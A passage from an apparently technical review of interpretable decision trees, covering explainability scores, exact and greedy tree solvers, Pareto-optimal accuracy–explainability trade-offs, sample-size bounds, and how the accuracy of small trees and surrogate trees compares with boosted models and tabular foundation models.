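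The preference for questions with few answers is harder to defend when the questions are about different things. Another test used a neural network trained to approve or refuse bank loans, based on artificial data that Torfah and colleagues had created. In these data, most of the refusals went to applicants under 30 and to applicants aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income below $6,000. Credit score and number of dependents were random. The questions about credit score and dependents had two possible answers each, while age had three and income had four, so a score that favors few answers favors the two questions that had nothing to do with how the researchers assigned refusals. Only the separate accuracy measure can make the search choose age and income instead.

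The weights generally come from the user. A user of the 2021 program writes the predicates, including the boundaries between their answers, and enters a weight for each predicate, so an expert can choose boundaries that people in the field already know. In the 2025 tests, Joshi and colleagues instead divided the range of each numerical feature into three equal parts. A biologist may see no particular meaning in the boundary between the lowest and middle thirds of a protein measurement's range, but the resulting question gets the same weight as any other.

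Neither study tested whether people understand a tree with a score of 22 better than one with 21, or whether the weights match the questions that people find easy. A user can set the weights to reflect personal taste, and the score may then summarize that taste fairly. Using the same weights for other readers requires evidence that those readers share the taste, or that trees chosen with those weights make them faster or more accurate. Because such measures only approximate what a user prefers, Torfah and colleagues conclude that a program should show the whole range of best trade-offs between accuracy and explainability and let the user choose, rather than pick one best model itself.

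## How are the best trade-offs between accuracy and explainability found?

The user has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler tree. They can set a size limit in advance and ask for the most accurate tree within it. They can also set a penalty for each leaf, and the program then minimizes the sum of errors and penalties. Alternatively, the program can return every tree that represents a best trade-off, and the user picks one afterwards.

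### A fixed size limit

Limiting a tree's size makes explainability a constraint, so accuracy is the only objective left to maximize. The limit can apply to depth, the number of internal nodes, or both, as in the solver that *MurTree* (2020) describes.

Even a tight limit leaves many trees to choose from. Suppose there are p yes/no questions and no path asks the same one twice. A tree of depth d or less is either a single leaf or a question with a smaller tree under each of its two answers. Ignoring the labels on the leaves, the number of possible trees is therefore

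T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², with T(0, p) = 1.

With ten questions, there are 1,001 trees of depth two or less, about 5.3 million of depth three or less, and about 56 trillion of depth four or less.

C4.5 and CART, a program that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, avoid this search by choosing one question at a time and never going back. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that after a poor choice near the top, such a program can spend many further questions on undoing the mistake. (Their own count of trees for depth four is far higher, about 9 × 10²⁰, because their formula puts sixteen branches below a level of four questions, which has only eight.)

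An exact solver finds the best tree without checking every possible tree. Once a question has divided the examples into two groups, the best subtree for one group doesn't depend on the subtree for the other. The solver can work out each subtree separately, store it and reuse it whenever a different order of questions leads to the same group. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports that this technique, called dynamic programming, now handles hundreds of thousands of examples, although the running time still grows exponentially with the number of features and the maximum tree size.

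Numerical features make the search harder because each possible threshold adds another possible split. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) reports that an earlier solver, ConTree, finds optimal trees of depth four on medium-sized numerical data sets. The paper presents a successor that returns a good tree early, keeps improving it, and proves it optimal if given enough time.

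*Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) notes that limiting a tree's depth greatly shrinks the search but excludes the best tree if it is deeper than the limit. Fixing the tree's shape is even more restrictive. BinOCT, a solver from 2019, considers only complete trees, in which every path has the same length. Only one of the 429 possible shapes for a binary tree with eight leaves is complete. On a small artificial data set called Monk1, BinOCT's tree contained two useless questions and was 91% accurate, while Hu and colleagues found a tree that was 100% accurate.

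With any limit, the user doesn't see the trees just beyond it. If the best tree with five questions is right 80% of the time and a sixth question would raise that to 90%, a program with a limit of five won't show this.

### A price for every leaf

The alternative is to let the size vary and minimize

training error + λ × number of leaves,

where the training error is the share of training examples the tree gets wrong and λ (lambda) is the price of a leaf. If λ is 0.01, an additional leaf has to correct at least 1% of the examples to pay for itself.

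CART uses a sum of this kind for pruning, in a procedure called cost-complexity pruning. It first grows a large tree. Replacing a branch that has L leaves with a single leaf saves L − 1 leaves but adds some errors, so it pays off once

λ > added error / (L − 1).

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Removing one branch with two leaves would add 2 errors, and removing another with four leaves would add 15. The thresholds are 0.002 for the first branch and 0.015/3 = 0.005 for the second. As λ rises from zero, the program removes the smaller branch first and the larger one later, until only a single leaf remains. This produces a sequence of shrinking trees, each the best pruned version of the original for some range of λ.

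To pick one, van der Linden and colleagues take a value of λ from each range (the geometric mean of its end points, about 0.0032 for the range from 0.002 to 0.005). They use cross-validation to find the most accurate value, then use that value to prune a tree grown on all the data. This picks the tree size that predicts best, so anyone who wants a smaller tree for readers' sake has to set λ higher.

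The sequence can skip sizes, since one step may remove several leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studies how to prune a given tree optimally to any size. This is easy if pruning only replaces branches with leaves. The program works upward from the leaves and records, for each node, the fewest errors possible after removing one question, two questions, and so on. At a node with two branches, it tries every way of dividing the removals between them and keeps the best.

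C4.5 can also delete a node together with one of its branches and move the other branch up. Harviainen and colleagues prove that optimal pruning with this operation is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every tree probably doesn't exist. They still computed all the best trade-offs between removed nodes and added errors on standard test data, where the usual pruning heuristics came close to the optimum. If this holds more widely, the larger losses come from how the program grew the tree, and pruning can't repair them.

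Hu and colleagues minimize the same kind of sum, but over all binary trees instead of the pruned versions of one tree. Their program builds trees by splitting leaves, and it marks some leaves as final. Further splits add leaves and cannot remove the errors in the final ones. Any tree grown from a partial tree therefore has a sum at least as large as the errors in the partial tree's final leaves plus λ times its current number of leaves. If this lower bound is no better than the sum for the best tree found so far, the program drops the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

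For example, suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has five leaves and an error of 20%, for an objective value of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A partial tree has seven leaves, and those marked as final already misclassify 18% of the examples. The partial tree and all its extensions will have objective values of at least 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25, so the program can discard it without examining the extensions.

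The penalty for each leaf, λ, also restricts what an optimal tree can look like. Hu and colleagues used records of 7,215 people to predict who would be arrested within two years of release, with λ = 0.005. At that setting, an optimal tree has at most 1/(2λ) = 100 leaves, because always guessing the more common class is wrong at most half the time, and the penalty for more than 100 leaves would exceed 0.5. Every question must apply to at least 73 people. A question with two leaves directly below it must increase the number of correct predictions by at least 37. A question higher up may add fewer, as long as the questions below it make up the difference. Programs that choose one question at a time often miss such combinations, because they select each question for its immediate benefit. The optimal tree was right for 66.9% of the people.

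Hu and colleagues found that trees from CART and BinOCT were often optimal or close to it across seven data sets, but on most of the data sets, none of these trees matched the training accuracy of the new program's best tree. The follow-up study *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) also reports better combinations of training accuracy and number of leaves than CART, BinOCT and another solver produced. It adds that nobody could tell how close CART's trees were to optimal without an exact solver.

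Later solvers have made the penalty for tree size more flexible. The one in *MurTree* penalizes internal nodes instead of leaves. If it first runs with a penalty of zero, it stores enough optimal subtrees to then give the best tree for any other penalty immediately. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) combines a penalty with hard limits, including an optional limit on the number of different features in the tree. Such a limit would cover something that Joshi and colleagues' explainability score leaves out, because the score counts a predicate again each time it reappears.

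Later work has extended exact search in other directions. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* applies the penalty per leaf to trees that predict numbers, and *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) combines search strategies for both kinds of tree in a single framework. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) adapts an exact solver to find the smallest tree that makes exactly the same predictions as a given one. For instance, the taxiing tree that begins with the time of day has twice as many internal nodes as its equivalent that begins with position. The smallest tree is just as accurate as the original, but finding it is NP-hard, and the method is practical only for small trees.

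The method used to control tree size seems to have little effect on accuracy on new cases. Van der Linden and colleagues compared six ways of tuning optimal trees on up to 180 real data sets, including limits on depth and on the number of nodes, a penalty per node, and a penalty on average path length. All six gave more accurate trees than no tuning, and none was significantly more accurate than the others. Tuning the depth was by far the fastest but gave slightly larger trees. On artificial data with errors in the labels, the penalty on average path length did worse than most of the others.

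### Trees that no price selects

Some of the best trade-offs cannot be found by weighing accuracy against explainability, whatever weight each is given. "Best" here means Pareto-optimal, which can be defined without weights. One tree dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A tree is Pareto-optimal if no other allowed tree dominates it.

Torfah and colleagues published accuracy and explainability values for three diagrams of the taxiing monitor, where accuracy means agreement with the monitor. The table adds an invented fourth diagram and shows the result of maximizing accuracy + k × explainability for different values of k.

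| Diagram | Accuracy | Explainability | k = 0.1 | k = 2/9 | k = 1 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.705 | 0.821 | 1.56 | **6.31** |
| Position and time | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.989 | **1.098** | **1.79** | 6.24 |
| Invented | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.999 | 1.096 | 1.71 | 5.66 |
| Clouds, time and position | 0.94 | 0.71 | **1.011** | **1.098** | 1.65 | 5.20 |

All four diagrams are Pareto-optimal within this group, since each is more accurate and less explainable than the one above it in the table. However, the invented diagram never ranks first. The diagram with clouds ranks first if k is below 2/9, the one with position and time if k is between 2/9 and about 4.8, and the one with time only if k is higher.

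Trying more values of k wouldn't give the invented diagram the highest total. Its two neighbors have an average accuracy of (0.90 + 0.94)/2 = 0.92, the same as its own, and an average explainability of (0.89 + 0.71)/2 = 0.80, which is 0.01 higher. For any positive k, the neighbors' average total is therefore higher by 0.01 × k, so at least one of them has a higher total than the invented diagram. If k is zero, only accuracy counts, and the diagram with clouds has the highest total.

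A user could still have good reason to want the invented diagram. Someone who needs an accuracy of at least 0.91 can choose between two diagrams, and the invented one is more explainable. The user can find it easily by setting a hard limit, for example by searching for the most accurate diagram with an explainability of at least 0.75.

Ordinary trees can have the same problem when two questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the best tree with one leaf has an error of 50%, the best with two leaves 48%, and the best with four leaves 0%. The two-leaf tree has a lower total of error plus λ per leaf than the single leaf only if λ is below 0.02, and a lower total than the four-leaf tree only if λ is above 0.24. No value of λ satisfies both conditions.

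Torfah and colleagues saw a version of this in practice with MinDS, a program that learns sets of rules by minimizing a single weighted sum. They ran it with 15 different weights, and it produced no counterpart to some of the diagrams that their own method had found. Different weights can also produce the same result, so a user may run such a program many times without finding anything new.

Dynamic programming can avoid the problem by storing a set of trade-offs for each group of examples instead of a single best subtree. To combine two branches, the solver pairs every trade-off on the left with every one on the right, adds their values and discards the dominated pairs. *Optimal Decision Trees for Nonlinear Metrics* (2020) does this for false positives and false negatives. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) does it for trees that recommend what people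 could change after an unfavorable decision, where easier changes work less often. Joshi and colleagues' explainability score is also a sum over nodes, so the same approach could in principle work for it if the solver also tracked the node budget.

### Dividing up the range

In 2021, Torfah and colleagues instead used a general-purpose solver that can handle many kinds of models and scores. They first drew sample cases and recorded the opaque model's output for each. They then translated the search for a good diagram into a weighted maximum satisfiability problem, in which variables can be true or false, some conditions on them are compulsory, and others earn points when met. The solver looks for the assignment that meets all the compulsory conditions and earns the most points.

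Some compulsory conditions ensure that the diagram is valid. Each node has exactly one predicate, and each answer leads either to a class or to a node further down a fixed list, which prevents loops. Others trace every sample through the diagram and record whether it reaches the class the model gives it. The diagram gets points for every sample on which it agrees with the model, for every unused node, and for the predicates it uses.

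A single run maximizes a weighted sum, so it always returns a Pareto-optimal diagram but can't reach all of them. Torfah and colleagues solve this by repeating the search with upper and lower bounds on explainability. If the four diagrams in the table were the best available, explainability moved in steps of 0.01, and both measures had equal weight, the search could go as follows:

1. Without any bounds, the solver returns the diagram with position and time, which has the highest sum (1.79). Any other Pareto-optimal diagram must either be more accurate and less explainable than this one or the other way round.
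2. The solver searches again with explainability at 0.88 or below. Now the invented diagram has the highest sum (1.71 against 1.65). Its accuracy is above 0.90, so it is Pareto-optimal.
3. With explainability at 0.78 or below, the solver finds the diagram with clouds.
4. With explainability at 0.90 or above, it finds the diagram with time only.
5. The gaps remain. Between 0.80 and 0.88, the solver might return a diagram with an accuracy of 0.86 and an explainability of 0.84. The diagram with position and time dominates it, so the program discards it and continues the search at 0.83 or below. A gap is closed when the solver reports that no diagram is left in it.

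In step 2, the upper bound removes the neighbor that had kept the invented diagram from ranking first. Torfah and colleagues prove that the method finds every Pareto-optimal pair of values for the given samples. They also prove that these pairs include the values of the top-scoring diagram under any formula for combining the two measures, as long as improving either measure always raises the combined score.

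The program keeps only one diagram for each pair of accuracy and explainability values. If two diagrams have the same values but contain different questions, the user sees only one of them, even though an expert might find the other far more sensible.

Torfah and colleagues ran the method on three models, with diagrams of up to seven nodes and two sample sizes for each model.

| Model | Samples | Pareto-optimal points | Points explored | Median time per point | Longest time for a point |
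|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 338 | 4 | 20 | 1 s | 3 s |
| Theorem prover | 703 | 3 | 28 | 4 s | 18 s |
| Taxiing monitor | 333 | 7 | 25 | 6 s | 389 s |
| Taxiing monitor | 555 | 5 | 26 | 11 s | 617 s |
| Bank loans | 365 | 7 | 27 | 9 s | 388 s |
| Bank loans | 608 | 4 | 27 | 18 s | 1,299 s |

Each run found between three and seven Pareto-optimal points, few enough for a person to compare. For all three models, the larger sample produced fewer points, possibly because in a small sample some diagrams are Pareto-optimal only because they happen to classify one or two cases correctly. The method's main weakness is its running time. Most searches took seconds, but one took more than 21 minutes, and the problem given to the solver grows with every case added to the sample.

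### Searching first and checking afterwards

Joshi and colleagues' method from 2025 is faster because it promises less. They call a tree locally Pareto-optimal if no tree that is only slightly better dominates it. To define "slightly", the user sets a window with a width of δ_c for accuracy and δ_e for explainability. A tree with accuracy c and explainability e is locally Pareto-optimal if no allowed tree has

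- an accuracy between c and c + δ_c,
- an explainability between e and e + δ_e, and
- a higher value than the original on at least one of the two.

Every Pareto-optimal tree meets this definition, but some bad trees can too. With an accuracy window of 0.02, a tree with an accuracy of 0.70 can be locally Pareto-optimal even if an equally explainable tree reaches 0.90, as long as no tree between 0.70 and 0.72 dominates it. The program drops the worse tree if it finds both, but if it finds only the worse one, it does not warn the user.

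The first phase looks for good candidate trees with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used by programs that play board games. The search starts from an empty position and fills it with either a question or a class. A question creates a new empty position under each of its answers. The program then completes the tree at random, computes its accuracy and explainability, and uses the results to decide which partial trees to explore further. It keeps the trees that no other tree found so far dominates, so the user can stop the search at any time and use those.

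The second phase checks each candidate with an ordinary satisfiability solver, which determines whether a better tree exists inside the window instead of maximizing points. If the solver finds a better tree, that tree replaces the candidate and is checked in turn. If none exists, the candidate is locally Pareto-optimal. Candidates that the solver can't finish checking in time stay on the list without this guarantee.

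In the main tests, each phase of the new method had ten minutes, and the 2021 program, restricted to trees, had twenty. The 2021 program finished on two of the four main benchmarks (the taxiing monitor and Balance Scale), where it found a total of twelve Pareto-optimal points. The first phase of the new method found eight of these without the solver. On Car Evaluation and Yeast, which have more features, the 2021 program returned nothing in twenty minutes. The new method returned at least four trees for each and showed two of them to be locally Pareto-optimal.

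The guarantee is more local on some benchmarks than on others. The explainability window was always 5. On Balance Scale, Car Evaluation and Yeast, which used equal weights, every possible explainability score lay between 15 and 20, so the window covered every tree at least as explainable as the candidate. Only the accuracy window, about 0.02 wide, restricted the check on these benchmarks.

### What the samples can support

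Both methods measure accuracy on a sample of cases, and their guarantees of optimality hold for that sample. To say something about all cases, Torfah and colleagues use two bounds from learning theory. Let N be the number of allowed diagrams, ε (epsilon) the tolerance and δ (delta) the accepted risk of failure. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the diagram that does best on the sample is within ε of the best allowed diagram on all cases, if the number of samples is at least

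- log(N/δ)/ε, assuming that one of the allowed diagrams reproduces the model exactly, or
- 2 log(2N/δ)/ε², without that assumption.

The guarantee is relative to the other diagrams allowed, so if all of them imitate the model poorly, the best one does too.

Torfah and colleagues made the assumption and set both ε and δ to 0.05, which gave 333 samples for the taxiing monitor. But the monitor is a tree with more than 800 nodes, and even the most accurate of the three published diagrams disagreed with it on 6% of the samples. A diagram that reproduced the monitor exactly would have agreed on all of them. Without the assumption, the same ε and δ would require about 14,000 samples, roughly forty times as many. The slowest part of the method would then be much slower, because the solver has to process every sample.

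Joshi and colleagues dropped the assumption and accepted a much larger tolerance, with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. Under the guarantee as they state it, a tree with a measured accuracy of 0.916 could have a true accuracy anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

Yet their program ranks trees by accuracy differences far smaller than the tolerance of 0.25. In the taxiing test, the first phase produced a tree with an accuracy of 0.916 and an explainability of 14. The solver then found a tree with an accuracy of 0.918 and the same explainability, which therefore dominated the first. Joshi and colleagues set the accuracy window to ten divided by the number of samples, so a window of 0.023 implies about 435 samples. With that many samples, the second tree classified about one more correctly than the first, while the tolerance of 0.25 corresponds to about 109.

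The bound is cautious because it has to cover every allowed tree at once. But even for a single tree chosen in advance, an accuracy of 0.916 measured on 435 cases has a standard error of about 0.013, which is six times the difference between the two trees. There is therefore almost no reason in the data to prefer the second tree, and a user who finds the first easier to read would lose little by choosing it.

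A user can get more reliable accuracy estimates for the few trees on the list, without repeating the search, by comparing them on a much larger fresh sample. This is practical if the opaque model is quick to query, because large samples are a problem only for the solver, and a finished tree can classify thousands of new cases almost instantly. However, the new sample can't recover a better tree that the search discarded because of a few unrepresentative cases.

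## How much accuracy does a small tree give up?

On ordinary tables of data, a well-chosen tree with at most sixteen leaves is often about as accurate as a far larger tree. Single trees usually fall further short of the best models of other kinds, by between one or two percentage points and nearly twenty in the comparisons below.

### Optimal and greedy trees of the same size

In the broadest comparison of tree learners, van der Linden and colleagues tested optimal trees against those of CART, which is greedy (it chooses one question at a time). They used 180 data sets, each with two classes, at most 50 features and at most 100,000 examples. The optimal trees were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate on new cases with a depth limit of three, and 1.0 points more accurate with a limit of four.

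The gap at depth four was larger on larger data sets. It averaged 0.2 points (standard error 0.4) on data sets with up to 250 examples, which may well be due to chance, and 1.6 points (standard error 0.2) on larger ones. Additional examples often just confirm the same greedy choices, though some researchers had expected more data to close the gap. On artificial data generated by a tree of depth three, CART with a depth limit stayed at about 98% accuracy however many examples it received. Without a limit it reached 100%, but it used eleven leaves when eight were enough.

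These gains depend on tuning the tree's size by cross-validation. An optimal tree fits its training data, including any chance patterns, as closely as its size allows. When van der Linden and colleagues drew small training samples from three large data sets, untuned optimal trees were less accurate than CART's trees of the same depth. Tuning made the optimal trees more accurate than CART's, though it mattered less as the samples grew. The tuning methods did about equally well overall, but tuning the number of nodes worked significantly better than tuning the depth on the 82 data sets with 250 to 10,000 examples.

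A comparison at one depth gives little information about other sizes, so Van der Linden and colleagues also averaged the accuracy of trees with 1 to n leaves, giving a tree with i leaves a weight of 1/i so that small trees count most. Optimal trees did significantly better on this measure too. On one artificial data set, with n = 20, optimal trees scored 84.7% and CART 84.0%. The measure somewhat understates the difference because 28% of the weight goes to the one-leaf tree, which has no questions and is the same for both methods. Without it, the gap would be about one percentage point.

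### What more leaves add

CART with practically no depth limit was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth four, but the difference was not statistically significant and CART's trees were much larger. On a data set about electricity, the two were about equally accurate with 10,000 training examples, although the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred. With more data, unlimited CART kept improving on the three large data sets, and its largest trees had tens of thousands of nodes. A tight size limit therefore reduces accuracy more when there is enough data to support fine distinctions.

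The extra leaves usually add few questions per case. On artificial data, CART's trees had an average path length close to that of the optimal trees, except when the data were very noisy.

More leaves can also reduce accuracy. When van der Linden and colleagues mislabeled many artificial examples, CART with no size limit grew larger trees that were less accurate than the small ones. On some real data, tuning for accuracy produces very small trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that tuned CART trees had three nodes (one question and two leaves) on data sets about rice, raisins and breast cancer. On data about blood donors, the average was 166 nodes.

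Accuracy and explainability can even improve together. Zhang and Gionis (2022), in *Regularized impurity reduction*, changed how C4.5 chooses its questions so that it also favors short paths. In their example, which predicts whether people want to see a speed-dating partner again, the average path fell from 5.9 questions to 4.9, and the tree's AUC rose from 0.779 to 0.790. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. They chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show that such improvements are common.

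### Newer tree learners

Exact search is slow, so recent work has tried to get most of its benefit in less time. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy choices do the most harm near the root. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly there and chooses greedily further down, then improves the lower branches. On bicycle-rental data it took about ten seconds, compared with about a thousand for an exact solver, with little loss in accuracy or increase in tree size. They also prove that for any depth limit there are data on which greedy learning does barely better than chance while SPLIT is nearly always right. The gap is rarely that large on real data. They cite earlier studies that found an average gap of one to two points between greedy and optimal trees, and up to ten points on some data sets.

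*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy trees of depth six or less with trees from GOSDT, an exact solver that penalizes each leaf, on 79 two-class data sets. The greedy trees were slightly more accurate, and GOSDT's were much smaller. This doesn't contradict van der Linden and colleagues, who gave both methods the same depth limit. The result suggests that a good solver can use far fewer nodes with a small loss of accuracy, although GOSDT took roughly a hundred times as long as the greedy program.

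A less favorable result for exact search comes from Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*. They trained a neural network on artificial data sets to produce a finished tree directly from a table of examples, and tested it on 64 real tasks with at most 100 to 1,000 training examples. All trees had a maximum depth of five. These are the average AUC values for tasks with two classes and up to 200 training examples, on two collections of data sets:

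| Tree learner | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| DL8.5 (optimal) | 0.604 | 0.691 |
| CART (greedy) | 0.670 | 0.759 |
| MotherTree | 0.692 | 0.766 |
| MotherTree with further training on the task | 0.680 | 0.772 |

DL8.5 maximizes accuracy on the training data and has no penalty for extra nodes. With 200 examples and up to 32 leaves, it probably fits a lot of noise, as the untuned optimal trees did in van der Linden and colleagues' tests. Scoring by AUC may also hurt it, because a tree can have the best possible accuracy and still rank cases badly. MotherTree's advantage shrank with more data, and at the larger sample sizes plain CART beat the optimal trees and most of the others.

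### Single trees against boosted trees and neural networks

Programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost build boosted trees, which are collections of often hundreds of trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Their combined prediction is usually more accurate than a single tree's, but it can't be read as one path. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that XGBoost beat a single decision tree on all seven data sets in a test. The smallest difference in F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 1.5 points, the median was 4.2 and the largest was 19. An ordinary neural network also beat the single tree on all seven data sets. A random forest, which averages many trees, beat it on five and lost to it on two. The test compares types of model, not tree sizes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a tree would lose if it were limited to ten questions.

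Boosted trees were for years the standard to beat on tabular data, but tabular foundation models have now overtaken them on several benchmarks. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, and they can use a new table of labelled examples to predict further cases without retraining. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the top ten of the TabArena benchmark is either such a model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that an earlier version, TabPFN-3, had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. The margin can be modest. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828 over 49 data sets.

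To be "as accurate as anything else," a small tree therefore has to match better models than it did a few years ago. Better models can also be used to train trees, and Craven and Shavlik's surrogates, trained this way, outperformed trees grown directly from the data. The newer evidence is mixed. Wang and Johansson trained CART on labels from TabPFN, and with 200 training examples the resulting trees were slightly worse on two-class tasks than ordinary CART trees. With 1,000 examples, they ranked above all the other tree learners.

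### Is there a trade-off at all?

Many introductions to the field present accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) places decision trees among the most readable models and deep neural networks among the most accurate, and describes a general trend in which accuracy falls as readability rises. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose group has developed several exact tree solvers, rejected this as a general rule. She argued that on many problems with tabular data, some interpretable model is about as accurate as any other, so people who make high-stakes decisions should look for it before using an opaque one.

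Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr gave a reason to expect such models. With limited data, many models usually have nearly the same error, and this group is called the Rashomon set. If the group is large and varied, it is likely to include a simple model. Babbar and colleagues computed such sets for trees, counting a tree as near-optimal if its error plus a penalty of 0.02 per leaf was within 0.01 of the minimum. Their fast method found 27 of these trees for a data set about rearrests and 850 for one about spam. An expert therefore often has a choice of small trees. But these trees are only close to the best small tree, which may still be much less accurate than a boosted model.

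Noise in the outcomes strengthens the argument. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) summarizes research in which noisy outcomes make simple trees competitive with complicated ones. A calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose that each label is flipped with probability q, whatever the case, and that a model matches the underlying rule in a share a of cases. Its measured accuracy is then

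a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + a(1 − 2q).

Flipping each label with probability q multiplies the difference in measured accuracy between any two models by 1 − 2q. If a complex model matches the rule perfectly and a small tree matches it in 95% of cases, the gap is five points without noise. With q = 0.2, the measured accuracies are 80% and 77%, and with q = 0.4 they are 60% and 59%. In practice, noise will also make the rule harder for the complex model to learn, because genuine exceptions are hard to distinguish from flipped labels.

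How reassuring this is depends on the source of the noise. If two loan applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, no model can predict both, and the smaller gap is the real difference in performance. If the noise comes from clerical errors, the tree still misclassifies 5% of applicants, and the noisy test hides some of that error.

The argument also depends on each feature being meaningful on its own. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that each split in an ordinary tree uses a single feature, which puts trees at a disadvantage on very large data sets with poorly defined features. In image data, for example, the brightness of one pixel is almost useless for telling whether a photo shows a sparrow, because the bird can be anywhere in the picture.

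Smooth relationships are hard for a small tree to fit, even with only two meaningful features. Suppose x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether x + y is greater than 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, which a one-line formula describes exactly but a tree has to approximate with steps. If the tree divides x into k equal strips and asks one question about y in each, the best thresholds leave an error of 1/(4k). Getting the error down to 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and halving that error takes 100 leaves. In van der Linden and colleagues' tests with boundaries of this kind, CART with no size limit was slightly more accurate than small optimal trees but needed far more leaves.

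Sometimes a better feature removes the need for a large tree. A tree that splits on the sum x + y needs only two leaves. Similarly, a lender can ask about the ratio of debt to income instead of each separately. In *Talking Trees* (2025), an AI agent prepares the features and builds the tree, and its trees fall between the smallest and the most accurate in the comparison.

For images, a tree first needs meaningful features to work with. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) used a model to convert photos of birds into concepts people can understand. A tree of depth eight then classified 57% of the photos from these concepts and passed the rest to an opaque model. Together, the two models were as accurate as a comparable system with a neural network in place of the tree. However, a tree of depth eight can have up to 256 leaves, and the step from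 pixels to concepts remains opaque.

Part of the dispute comes from treating "interpretable" and "small tree" as the same thing. In Billa and colleagues' tests of interpretable classifiers, the explainable boosting machine did slightly better than the rest. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. Most of the other methods, including both kinds of tree, were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their tests alone can't settle the dispute, but they cite work by Kruschel and colleagues on additive models like this one as strong evidence against a general trade-off. On the data set where XGBoost beat the single tree by 19 points, *XNNTab*'s own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within half a point of XGBoost. Such results support Rudin's position on interpretable models, but they don't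 show that a small tree can match an opaque model's accuracy.

### What a surrogate's average hides

With a surrogate tree, the original model still makes the decisions, so using a small tree lowers fidelity to that model, not the accuracy of the decisions. A surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes a tenth of the cases, and the percentage doesn't show which ones.

Suppose a model has processed 1,000 loan applications. It approved the 450 employees with high incomes and refused the 450 with low incomes. The other 100 applicants were self-employed and had high incomes, and the model refused them all. A surrogate tree that splits only on income agrees with the model on every employee and on none of the self-employed, so its fidelity is 90%. A reader of the tree would wrongly conclude that the model approves self-employed people with high incomes.

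The algorithm worked as intended when it grew this tree. The method in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* scores a question by how much it reduces Gini impurity, a measure similar to entropy, with each region weighted by its share of the cases. The question about income reduces the impurity from 0.495 to 0.164, while one about self-employment reduces it only to 0.45, so the income question comes first. A second question would correct the error if the node limit allowed it, but smaller groups are often separated later. Separating out a group with 1% of the cases may reduce the weighted impurity by less than 0.02, while perfectly dividing an evenly mixed region with 10% of the cases reduces it by 0.05. An exact solver that maximizes overall fidelity would also choose the larger region, since dividing it adds five percentage points of fidelity and separating the small group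 adds at most one.

Overall fidelity sets a lower bound on the fidelity within any group. If overall fidelity is F and a group contains a share p of the cases, the group's fidelity is at least 1 − (1 − F)/p, or zero if that is negative.

| Group's share of cases | Lowest possible fidelity if F = 90% | Lowest possible fidelity if F = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
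| 50% | 80% | 90% |

The small taxiing tree has a fidelity of 90% and does not test for cloud type. If the six cloud types were equally common, the tree could disagree with the monitor in up to 60% of cases with one type, because all of its disagreements could involve that type.

Other averages have the same weakness. If a model labels 10% of patients "high risk", a surrogate with no questions that always predicts "low risk" has a fidelity of 90%. The F1 score shows the problem here, because it is zero for a tree that never finds a high-risk patient. But in the loan example, with approval as the class of interest, the F1 score is 0.90 and is no more informative than fidelity.

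One remedy is to measure fidelity separately for each group that matters to the reader, but this requires enough cases from each group. A group with a 5% share would contribute only about 17 of the 333 samples in Torfah and colleagues' smaller taxiing test, so one more disagreement would lower its measured fidelity by about six percentage points. The reader also has to think of the right groups, and the self-employed are easy to overlook when they don't appear in the tree.

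Schwartz and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by making the tree part of the classifier. Each leaf either gives the final answer or passes its cases to the opaque model. The simplest version grows an ordinary CART tree and then compares the two options in each leaf, with a penalty λ for every case passed on. If the tree is wrong in 20% of a leaf's training cases and the opaque model in 8%, the leaf passes its cases on whenever λ is below 0.12. On 15 real data sets, this version and two more elaborate ones were on average within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Such a tree leaves some decisions unexplained, but the reader can see from the path which ones.

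## Does tree size predict how well people can follow a tree?

The number of leaves predicts well how hard people think a small tree is to follow. It predicts less well how long they take to answer a particular question about the tree, because that depends mainly on how far down they have to read. Most of the evidence comes from small trees, and much of it from readers who had studied computing.

### A survey about animals

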